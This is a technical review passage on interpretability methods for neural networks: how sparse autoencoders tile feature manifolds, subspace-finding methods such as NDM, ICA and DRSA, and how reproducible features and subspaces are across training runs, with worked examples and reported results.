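The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised one that can use negative strengths. An ordinary SAE uses only non-negative strengths, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them. It therefore needs at least three atoms to capture a ring around the origin, but the definition requires capturing it with two.

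### Capture, tiling and dilution

Sparsity can even work against capture. If two atoms span the weekday plane, both must usually be active to represent a day. With seven atoms, one pointing at each day, each input needs only one active atom. A penalty on activity therefore favours the seven atoms if the dictionary is large enough to include them. This is a small case of Dorrell's result that a wide enough dictionary gives every ray its own atom.

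Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, the atoms divide the manifold into patches with little overlap, so moving along the manifold switches one atom off and the next one on. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point and their ranges overlap heavily, so no small group of them accounts for the whole manifold. Both can reconstruct activations accurately, so we can't tell from the reconstruction error which one has occurred.

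To test this, they built 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed them at random in 128 dimensions. Each sample was a sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The capture score was highest at about four active atoms, and SAEs with many active atoms diluted the manifolds. But four manifolds span about ten dimensions on average, so even at the peak, four active atoms could have captured them only partly.

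The benchmark is also easier than its description as a model of superposition suggests. If a line segment counts as one dimension, the spans of the 48 manifolds have 126 dimensions in total and the space has 128, so the manifolds are not in superposition by the paper's own definition. A linear map could separate them, so the experiment shows that SAEs can fragment manifolds even when the space has enough dimensions for all of them.

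Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and measured how much of each known manifold the best few atoms could reconstruct. This share kept rising as the number of atoms used went well past the number of dimensions the manifold spans, then levelled off, as dilution predicts. Non-negative strengths explain only some of the extra atoms, because k + 1 atoms with non-negative strengths are enough to cover every direction in a k-dimensional span.

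The atoms for weekdays mostly responded to particular days. For calendar years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. An atom that is active for 1907, 1917 and 1927 isn't a patch of a smooth curve. It may be a sign that the model also represents the last digit as a separate feature. If so, counting the atom as a fragment of the year manifold would exaggerate the dilution.

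### Grouping atoms by co-activation

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, we have to find out which atoms belong together. We can't reliably tell from the angles between them. On the weekday ring, the atoms for Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, and two atoms that together capture a plane can be perpendicular.

Bhalla and colleagues use co-activation instead. They set sᵢ to 1 when atom i is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

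p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how much atoms i and j depend on each other given the states of all the other atoms. Capture should give positive couplings within a group, shattering should give negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture. The method therefore groups atoms by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign.

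On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds, most clearly with about 8 to 16 active atoms. For Llama, the researchers took the three best atoms for each of colours, days and temperature and compared five measures of similarity. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while the angle between atoms failed to separate them. That test used only nine atoms, which the researchers selected using labels. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in an SAE with 32,768 atoms, and found an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The researchers don't report how many of the groups it proposed were spurious.

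A zero coupling means conditional independence only if every pattern of active atoms has nonzero probability, and a TopK SAE rules out all patterns with more than k active atoms. The model also can't correct for a shared topic that no atom represents. Finally, seven mutually exclusive dog breeds would produce the same negative couplings as seven patches of a ring. Telling a set of categories from a curve requires looking at how the activations are arranged in the subspace the atoms span.

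### What does one atom stand for?

A label such as "Tuesday" can accurately describe when an atom is active, even if the atom is one tile of a ring. But it is misleading to treat the atom as a separate part of the representation. If the days are evenly spaced around a ring of radius one, adding the Tuesday vector to a Friday activation gives a point 0.45 from the centre, in the direction halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. That point represents neither Tuesday nor both days at once. Counting atoms is also misleading, because a wider dictionary can divide the same ring into more tiles without the network representing anything more.

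Bhalla and colleagues argue that atoms are unstable because a manifold has many equally good tilings. The closest test of this explanation compares SAEs of different designs. The atoms matched poorly, and so did the codes on random text, but the codes matched well on inputs from a known manifold, as the explanation predicts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because the designs differed too. Most of these SAEs also reconstructed the activations well, so their codes had to preserve the shape of the manifold regardless of why the atoms differed.

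Instability can occur without manifolds. In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, every feature was a single direction, and TopK runs still gave different results. Even with AbsTopK, which could represent negative strengths, the codes differed because of the encoder. Klindt and colleagues had proposed weak encoders as a cause of unstable features, which seems right for the synthetic data. But weak encoders can't fully explain the instability on real activations, where the stronger encoder made the dictionaries less stable even though it reduced the error. Nelson and colleagues suspect a problem with the optimisation. Manifolds and hierarchies, both absent from their synthetic data, could also contribute.

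One way to test the manifold explanation is to check which atoms change between seeds. A smooth, evenly filled curve can be tiled starting from any point, so atoms for temperature or hue should shift. Seven tight weekday clusters with one atom each fix where the atoms go, so those atoms should recur even though they lie on a ring. Atoms for ordinary one-dimensional features should also recur. If these were as unstable as the atoms for temperature, manifolds would explain little of the disagreement between runs.

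## What do subspace-finding methods recover in practice?

An SAE learns single directions, which then have to be grouped into subspaces. Other methods look for whole subspaces from the start. The main example for language models is neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which Huang and Hahn used in their tests on GPT-2. NDM uses no labels and divides the entire activation space into orthogonal subspaces.

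### How NDM works

NDM assumes that features in the same group exclude each other and that different groups are independent. Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in the xy-plane and two more lie along the z-axis. Every activation is then a sum of at most one feature from each group. Projected onto the xy-plane, the activations fall on three lines, but projected onto the xz-plane, which mixes the groups, they spread over an area. With N points, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks like 1/N on a line but only like 1/√N in an area, so the correct split has shorter distances.

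The algorithm searches for such a split in four steps:

1. Multiply every activation by an orthogonal matrix R and cut the result into equal blocks, of 32 coordinates each for GPT-2 Small.
2. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour among a large set of other activations.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten these distances.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two blocks and divide it by their combined dimension. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold and resume training, until no pair exceeds the threshold.

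### Why shorter distances mean less dependence

The total correlation of blocks X₁, …, X_S is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X),

where H is entropy and X is the whole activation. It is zero exactly when the blocks are independent. Rotating the space doesn't change H(X), so we can lower C only by lowering the entropies of the blocks. A standard estimator, due to Kozachenko and Leonenko, computes these from distances:

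H(X_s) ≈ (d_s/N) Σ log εₙ + constant,

where d_s is the dimension of block s and εₙ is twice the distance from activation n to its nearest neighbour in that block. Shorter distances therefore mean lower entropies and less dependence between blocks. This makes NDM an approximate form of ISA, restricted to perpendicular subspaces.

The approximation is loose, because NDM minimises the distances instead of their logarithms. For example, typical distances of 10 and 1 in two blocks have a larger sum than distances of 6 and 2, but a smaller product. NDM would therefore select the split with 6 and 2, although the other split has the smaller sum of logarithms. Huang and Hahn report that taking logarithms didn't help in preliminary experiments. They also omit the factor d_s, which makes no difference while all blocks have the same size but gives large blocks too little weight after merging.

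Starting with small blocks and merging them also resembles ICA followed by grouping, and has a similar theoretical gap. No theorem guarantees that each of the least dependent small blocks lies inside one of the true larger blocks.

### A toy model with known groups

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on a case with a known answer by training a small network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20. For each group, 75 per cent of inputs activated one feature, chosen at random each time, and the rest activated none. The network placed the two groups in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces.

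NDM received only the activations. It started from six planes, rotated them until each depended on a single group, and merged them into two six-dimensional blocks. It recovered the correct groups, but each block had one dimension too many. It couldn't have returned five-dimensional blocks, because merging planes always gives an even number of dimensions. It also had to assign the two dimensions that the network hadn't used to one block or the other.

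Deciding which blocks to merge was easy in these experiments. In a toy model with four groups, the two pairs of blocks that belonged together had normalised mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, while all other pairs were below 0.03. Any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have given the same blocks.

Finding R was harder because the search often got stuck with one block that mixed two groups. Huang and Hahn therefore repeatedly remixed pairs of badly fitting blocks at random. This helped less in larger models. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, or 400 in 64, the final split was close to the true one but not exact.

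They also found that NDM worked on the toy models only if it looked for neighbours among very few activations, and they used four. They don't know why. Four points give a very poor estimate of entropy, so the success of the toy experiments is weak evidence for the explanation based on total correlation.

These experiments used only the toy networks whose groups were clearly perpendicular. When each group was inactive on 75 per cent of inputs instead of 25, the two groups' directions overlapped. Language models may also overlap the directions of groups that are rarely active, such as the names of chemical elements, and NDM can't represent overlapping subspaces.

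### Tests on GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true groups in GPT-2, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks where earlier researchers had traced how information moves through the network. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it is given a sentence about a war that lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17__ and has to favour endings above 32.

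Each of their five tests changes one piece of information in the input, such as the previous token or the starting year, and replaces one block at a time, as described earlier. If a single block holds the information, only replacing that block should have a large effect on the output.

Huang and Hahn measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ),

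where Δᵢ is the effect of block i and S is the number of blocks. G is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and 1 − 1/S if only one has any. Since a block may have a large effect just because it is big or varies a lot, they also compute G after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. NDM's overall score of 0.71 is the average of these three versions over the five tests. In the test on years, one 64-dimensional block out of 13 accounted for 66 per cent of the summed effects.

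Random rotations scored 0.21. The best baseline, "Feature", scored 0.56. It builds subspaces from an SAE with a method adapted from Engels and colleagues. It clusters atoms by cosine similarity, reconstructs activations from one cluster at a time, and takes the main directions of each cluster's reconstructions as a subspace. Because the test requires perpendicular blocks, each new subspace loses any part that overlaps with earlier ones. This puts the SAE at a disadvantage if its clusters are in superposition, so the comparison shows that SAE clusters make a worse perpendicular partition, but not that they represent the features worse.

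The baseline also had 7 to 9 blocks per layer, compared with 11 to 13 for NDM, so its highest possible score was about 0.87, compared with 0.91 for NDM. This difference explains little of the gap between their actual scores.

NDM's lead over the baseline varied between tests. For the previous token, NDM scored 0.89 and the baseline scored 0.55. The scores were much closer on the two tests at layer 8, where NDM scored 0.57 to the baseline's 0.55 on one and 0.61 to 0.53 on the other. Without the adjustments for dimension and variance, the baseline did better on both layer 8 tests.

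To find out what the blocks contain, Huang and Hahn looked for inputs with similar activations within a block. At layer 4, they found separate blocks for the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. But five of the 11 blocks, which together had 512 of the 768 dimensions, all represented the last few tokens in slightly different ways. They found no clear meaning for two others.

### Two larger models

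Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training. For example, a prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later ask for his field. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". Qwen copied about 60 per cent of the time.

To disrupt recall, they took activations from a run in which a made-up name replaced both mentions of Planck. Inserting one 256-dimensional block from that run made Qwen copy every time. To disrupt copying, they replaced only the first mention, and inserting the same block from this run did not change how often Qwen recalled the true answer. A different, 64-dimensional block affected copying but not recall. Some blocks in Gemma also affected only one of the two, while blocks from the baseline methods usually affected both.

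This is good evidence that NDM can separate two processes that other partitions mix. It doesn't show that either block contains everything its process needs, because nobody has traced these processes in detail. The results also come from the best of several settings tried for each model.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

NDM requires its blocks to be perpendicular, since R is an orthogonal matrix. If two independent features have directions 60 degrees apart, NDM has to merge them into one plane or leave some of one feature in the other's block. It doesn't whiten the activations first, which could have avoided the problem. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that the orthogonality assumption may be one reason some small blocks are hard to interpret.

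The blocks may also be far from independent. In the best setting for GPT-2, the merging threshold was 0.04 nats per dimension. Two blocks of 32 dimensions can share up to 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats without being merged, which is enough to distinguish about 13 equally likely values. Two blocks of 128 dimensions can share up to 10.24 nats, enough for about 28,000 values, or more than half of GPT-2's vocabulary. The actual dependence may be much lower, and NDM did reduce it compared with blocks of raw coordinates. But the threshold would allow several blocks to carry much the same information about recent tokens.

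In GPT-2, unlike in the toy models, the number of blocks depends on the threshold. Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of threshold, training schedule and number of candidate neighbours, and got between 5 and 19 blocks per layer. The average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and 22 of the 24 combinations beat the SAE baseline's 0.56. So the advantage over the baseline is robust, although 0.71 is somewhat inflated because they chose the best setting using the same five tests. But the tests can't determine the block sizes, since thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05 both scored 0.71 even though one gave 11 blocks at layer 6 and the other gave 15.

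The results also depend on the text used to collect activations. When Huang and Hahn replaced their usual dataset, MiniPile, with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the score at the best setting fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They suspect that MiniPile worked better because it is more diverse. We should expect some dependence on the text, as with exact ISA.

The NDM paper reports no reruns with other random seeds, and it compares settings only by score and number of blocks, not by the angles between the subspaces. We therefore don't know whether NDM would find the same subspaces twice. Reruns would take little compute, since one layer of GPT-2 Small takes about two hours on a single H100 GPU. They would also need to vary the starting value of the matrix R, which is always the identity.

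The starting point seems to matter. Huang and Hahn also tried a variant that repeatedly splits the space in two. Assigning the first quarter of the coordinates to one block and the rest to the other should be equivalent to assigning the last quarter instead, but the results were quite different. In the test on years, most of the effect was in a block of 162 dimensions with this variant, compared with 64 in the main version. The variant trained for fewer steps, so the comparison isn't clean, but the difference is a reason not to treat 64 as the true dimension of the network's representation of years.

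### Concepts that change separate pixels

Unlike NDM, which tests its blocks after finding them, earlier work on image models began with uniqueness theorems. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues call a method identifiable if it provably recovers the variables behind the images, up to order and scale. They assume that each variable has a single direction in the network's activation space and that there are as many variables as dimensions.

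ICA meets this standard if the variables are independent. For dependent variables, they propose two criteria based on how the variables affect the image:

- Under disjoint mechanisms, each variable changes its own set of pixels. The analyst looks for directions in activation space whose gradients with respect to the image don't overlap.
- Under independent mechanisms, the gradients may overlap but must be perpendicular. The relative sizes of their effects must also differ between at least two images. Otherwise, if two variables control the left and right halves of the sky, we couldn't rule out that they control the upper and lower halves.

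Both theorems require the network to encode the variables linearly and to ignore any change in the image that none of them could cause.

In the experiments, recovery depended heavily on choosing the right criterion. The score is 1 if each recovered direction predicts exactly one true variable. On images of four bars that occupied separate pixels, the disjoint criterion scored 1.00 and the independent one 0.24. On images of a single bar that changed in colour, width and position, the disjoint criterion scored 0.26 and the independent one 1.00. In a trained classifier, ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint criterion 0.37 when the variables were uncorrelated. When two of the variables were fairly strongly correlated, ICA scored 0.31 and the disjoint criterion 0.39.

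The disjoint criterion suits images better than text. A single verb can express an action, its tense and grammatical number, so these variables don't affect separate parts of the input.

### Including the network's prediction

All the methods so far can return a subspace that the network's later layers ignore. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, address this by including the network's response in the objective. They define the relevance of subspace k as

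R_k = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀc),

where a is the activation, the columns of U_k are perpendicular axes of the subspace, and c describes how the output responds to each coordinate. In the simplest version, c is the gradient of the output. Since R_k equals aᵀ(U_kU_kᵀ)c, rotating the axes inside the subspace leaves it unchanged. The objective can therefore identify at most the subspace.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. Suppose the activation has two coordinates and the output is a₂, so c = (0, 1). Let a₂ always equal 1, and let a₁ have mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. Ordinary principal component analysis chooses a₁ because it varies most, while PRCA correctly chooses a₂, the only coordinate that affects the output.

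But a direction can have high relevance without the network using it. If a₁ has a mean of 10 instead of zero, PRCA returns a direction 42 degrees away from a₂, even though the output still doesn't depend on a₁. Relevance multiplies the response by the activation, so a large mean activation shifts the result towards the mean. The problem could be common in layers after a ReLU, where no activation is negative.

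Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) extends the idea to several subspaces. It looks for a partition in which each subspace is highly relevant on some inputs and total relevance is balanced across the subspaces. If we replace c with a, whiten the activations and use one-dimensional subspaces, one version of DRSA becomes ICA with kurtosis, a fourth-order measure of non-Gaussianity.

To test DRSA, Chormai and colleagues divided the activations of image classifiers into four subspaces for each class. They deleted the image patches that mattered most to each subspace and measured how quickly the class score fell, with lower values meaning a faster fall. On one version of the classifier VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81, the same method without the network's response scored 3.20, and random subspaces scored 4.07. On a newer network, NFNet-F0, the method scored 1.96 both with and without the response.

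DRSA also exposed a flaw in VGG16. One of the four subspaces for the class "carton" responded to watermarks in Chinese characters, which often appear in the training photographs of cartons. Subtracting that subspace's unusually high contributions raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on images with artificially added watermarks. DRSA was useful here even though its subspaces are not guaranteed to be unique. The analyst chooses their number and size, the class, and the method for computing c, and the optimization starts from a random matrix and can stop at a local optimum.

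*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) keeps only the part of each activation that lies in a k-dimensional subspace, replaces the rest with an average, and looks for the subspace that best preserves the model's output probabilities on a given task. It repeats the search for different values of k, which can show how few dimensions are enough for the task. If k is larger than necessary, the extra directions are arbitrary.

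### What later work has changed

Newer methods don't require all subspaces to be at right angles to each other. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace each atom of an SAE with a small subspace and allow only a few subspaces to be active at once. They prove that an ordinary SAE splits a feature across many atoms if fewer atoms can be active than the feature has dimensions. Even if strengths can be negative, an SAE that activates one atom at a time needs 32 atoms to represent every point of a ring with at most 5 per cent error and 158 for at most 1 per cent, whereas two atoms are enough if both can be active at once.

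Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, reduced feature absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but on GPT-2 it also reconstructed the activations less accurately. In Mistral, the representation of months came mainly from 12 atoms in the SAE but from two groups in SASA, one of which contained the whole ring. Their proof that the best solution recovers the correct subspace covers only an idealised model with a single feature. For several features, they assume that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. With four features active at once, any two subspaces would have to be more than about 82 degrees apart.

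*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies a similar idea, block-sparse featurizers, to vision models. In a post about this work, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that most of the concepts they found have several dimensions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the ordinary SAE and sorts its atoms into groups that each span a low-dimensional subspace. The researchers set the number of groups themselves, at 512 or 768.

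*From Directions to Regions* models the activations as a collection of Gaussian regions, each with a centre and a few directions of local variation, instead of using global subspaces. Within a region, the factors are Gaussian, so their axes are as undetermined as in classical factor analysis.

Researchers have also returned to ICA. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), early studies found no gain in interpretability over SAEs, but Liu and Han showed in 2026 that ICA can perform comparably. They attribute the earlier results to implementations that didn't suit the scale and statistics of network activations. Better performance doesn't make the axes unique, because the theorem still requires independent sources and no more sources than dimensions.

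Some researchers present their subspaces as a convention. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) divides activations into four perpendicular parts at chosen cut-offs and describes these parts as a coordinate system for measurement, not as four modules inside the model.

The table compares the main methods. "Unique" refers to the best solution with unlimited data, which an actual run may not reach.

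| Method | Objective | Main assumptions | What is unique | Left to convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | Short distances to neighbours within blocks | Perpendicular, nearly independent groups | No theorem for the distance objective; exact ISA would fix the non-Gaussian blocks | Starting block size, merging threshold, text, axes within blocks |
| ICA | Coordinates as independent as possible | Independent sources, at most one Gaussian, no more sources than dimensions | Each axis, up to order, sign and scale | Measure of independence if the assumptions fail; any grouping of axes |
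| Disjoint mechanisms | Gradients that don't overlap in the image | Variables change separate pixels; the network encodes them linearly | Each axis, up to order and scale | How to balance violations of the assumptions |
| DRSA | High and balanced relevance to the prediction | Perpendicular subspaces; the attribution method describes the network's response | No theorem; at most the subspaces | Class, attribution method, number and size of subspaces |
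| SASA | Accurate reconstruction from few active subspaces | Few active features in nearly perpendicular subspaces | The subspace, proved only for a single feature | Number of groups, number active, strength of the penalty on dimension |
| Subspace that preserves the output | Output probabilities close to the original | A few dimensions are enough for the task | At most the subspace, and not even that if k is too large | Task, k, the average that replaces the rest |

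## How stable are features and subspaces across runs?

Nobody has reported whether NDM returns the same subspaces when it starts from a different rotation. Researchers have run many stability tests on SAEs, mostly comparing single atoms across runs. The groups measured different things, so one group's finding that 30 per cent of features recur doesn't necessarily contradict another's reported consistency of 0.80. To interpret either score, we also need to know what two unrelated dictionaries would get.

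### Resampling the data

The idea of testing whether a subspace is more stable than its axes comes from work on ICA. In 2002, Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues, in *A resampling approach to estimate the stability*, proposed a test that finds stable components of one or several dimensions. Their earlier conference paper, *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, gives the procedure for single components:

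1. Separate the data with ICA.
2. Draw points at random from the separated signals, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Some points then occur several times and others not at all.
3. Whiten the new dataset and run ICA on it again. The signals are already separated, so ICA should rotate them very little.
4. Repeat many times and record each rotation as a set of angles αᵢⱼ, one for each pair of axes.

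If αᵢⱼ varies a lot, the data barely distinguish axis i from axis j. The uncertainty of component i is the largest of these variances,

Uᵢ = maxⱼ Var(αᵢⱼ).

In the ring and coin example, the angle between the two ring axes would be random in each repetition, while the angles between the ring and the coin would stay near zero. The plane that the ring axes span is reliable even though the individual axes are not.

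The blocks that a method finds stable depend on the kind of evidence it uses. *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise*, by Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller, shows this on a mixture of seven signals, adding Gaussian noise to the data instead of resampling it. An algorithm that used only non-Gaussianity found five blocks: speech, music, uniform noise, a plane containing a sine and a cosine, and a plane containing two Gaussian noises. An algorithm that used only correlations over time put all three noises into one block, because none of them has structure in time.

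Studies of SAEs usually keep the data fixed and change the seed, which shows whether training reaches the same features from different starting points. Resampling the data would instead show whether the data are sufficient to determine those features.

### Matching atoms

The simplest way to compare two SAEs is to match each atom in one to the atom in the other with the highest cosine similarity, but several atoms can then match the same one. To prevent this, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They then report either the average cosine of the pairs or the fraction of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.

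Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They match encoder and decoder vectors separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both this measure and a looser one, the share of atoms with any match above 0.7.

An average score of 0.80 could mean that four fifths of the atoms recur exactly and the rest have perpendicular partners, or that every atom is 37 degrees from its partner. The threshold of 0.7 is lenient because it allows angles of almost 46 degrees.

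In a large space, unrelated atoms can't reach this threshold by chance. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 Small. The best match among 16,384 random atoms would have a cosine of about 0.14. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this on trained SAEs by randomly rotating one of the two dictionaries, which preserves all the angles inside it. After the rotation, no atom had a match above 0.7.

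Chance alone produces much higher cosine similarities in a low-dimensional space. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. The average cosine between matched atoms and true features was 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for a standard one. But 16 random directions in eight dimensions, matched one-to-one with the true features, would average about 0.6, so the standard SAE had recovered almost nothing.

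A match above 0.7 could also be a different feature with a similar direction. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched atoms are active on the same inputs. The median correlation between matched atoms' activity was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So most of these matched atoms represent the same feature, even if their directions differ somewhat.

### Comparing subspaces

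To compare two subspaces, we can use their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular axes of length one for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values σᵢ of Q_AᵀQ_B. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) combines them into a single score,

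overlap = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/m = tr(P_A P_B)/m,

where P_A and P_B are the perpendicular projections onto the subspaces and m is the dimension of the smaller one. The overlap is 1 if the larger subspace contains the smaller, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. It doesn't depend on the axes chosen inside either subspace.

The chance level, which is the expected overlap of two random subspaces, is the dimension of the larger one divided by d. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one, so by symmetry each of the d coordinates of a random unit vector has an average square of 1/d. A k-dimensional subspace therefore captures k/d of the vector's squared length on average. Taking k as the dimension of the larger subspace and applying this to every axis of the smaller one gives the expected overlap.

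The expected overlap between two random planes in 768 dimensions is only 0.0026. Similarly, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces of a space with roughly 4,000 dimensions. But two random 460-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 Small have an expected overlap of 0.60. Their intersection has at least 460 + 460 − 768 = 152 dimensions, because the full space has only 768.

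*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports subspace overlaps and their chance levels. It takes a cluster of atoms whose contributions to the activation partly cancel, and compares the subspace they span in one SAE with the corresponding subspaces in SAEs from four other seeds. The last column below gives the gain over chance as a fraction of the largest possible gain, (overlap − chance)/(1 − chance).

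| Model | Dimension of the subspace | Overlap between seeds | Chance | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |

After correcting for chance, the subspaces in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B are about equally reproducible, and neither is close to fully reproducible. The raw overlap makes the GPT-2 subspace look far more reproducible than the Pythia-6.9B one.

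### How many atoms recur?

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 atoms each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations, so any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

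Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They matched features one-to-one across runs of TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M. The average cosine was 0.80, and about 83 per cent of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Pairs with a high cosine also had similar explanations, which a language model rated 8.3 out of 10 for similarity on average, compared with 1.7 for the most poorly matched pairs. Rare features were less consistent than common ones, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

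These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's, because Song and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, used no threshold, and trained SAEs with fewer atoms on a different part of the network. For each type of SAE, they tried several training settings and reported the one with the highest consistency, so their result shows what careful tuning can achieve and may not be typical of SAEs.

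The share of features that are stable across runs can depend heavily on the training settings. Lim and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 atoms, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The share of stable features was 64 per cent with 64 active atoms, 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. Most atoms in the 256 setting were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable. Paulo and Belrose also found that features overlapped less between runs when more atoms were active, and more when training was longer. A stability figure therefore applies to a particular combination of network, method and settings.

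Lim and colleagues also found that atoms in crowded regions of the dictionary, meaning atoms whose ten nearest neighbours point in similar directions, recur across runs more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate the atoms. This is evidence against the idea that SAEs disagree mainly where many atoms cover the same region.

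### Wider dictionaries

The chosen number of atoms also affects which features appear. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. They moved single atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Atoms whose best match in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Atoms with a closer match usually made it worse, because the same information now appeared twice.

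Of the 1,536 atoms in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest atoms in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. A small SAE is therefore incomplete, even if training reliably produces the same atoms.

A different problem with larger dictionaries is that their atoms can be partly broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a large one. It described each atom as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 atoms. The atom for Albert Einstein, for example, split into scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. Given explanations of the parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the decompositions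 are incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms.

It isn't clear whether wider dictionaries are more or less stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as the number of atoms grew. Gerasimov and colleagues found that when the number of atoms quadrupled to 65,536, the share of features that almost never recur fell from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

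### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training activations | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
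|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch instead of per input. With 25 million activations, reconstruction was close to the reference, but five sixths of the BatchTopK features still didn't match. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well with different features.

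However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation only once and kept the number of training steps the same. These can't both be true, because with batches of 2,048, five million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. If they did use each activation once, the runs with less data also had far fewer training steps.

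The SAEs also seem to have started from the same initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the atom has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely with different seeds. SAEs with different seeds could therefore agree less than the table suggests.

Their theorem shows why data alone may not be enough. It proves that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the total grows, but it assumes that training finds the best solution and that the features are identifiable, meaning that all the best solutions have the same features.

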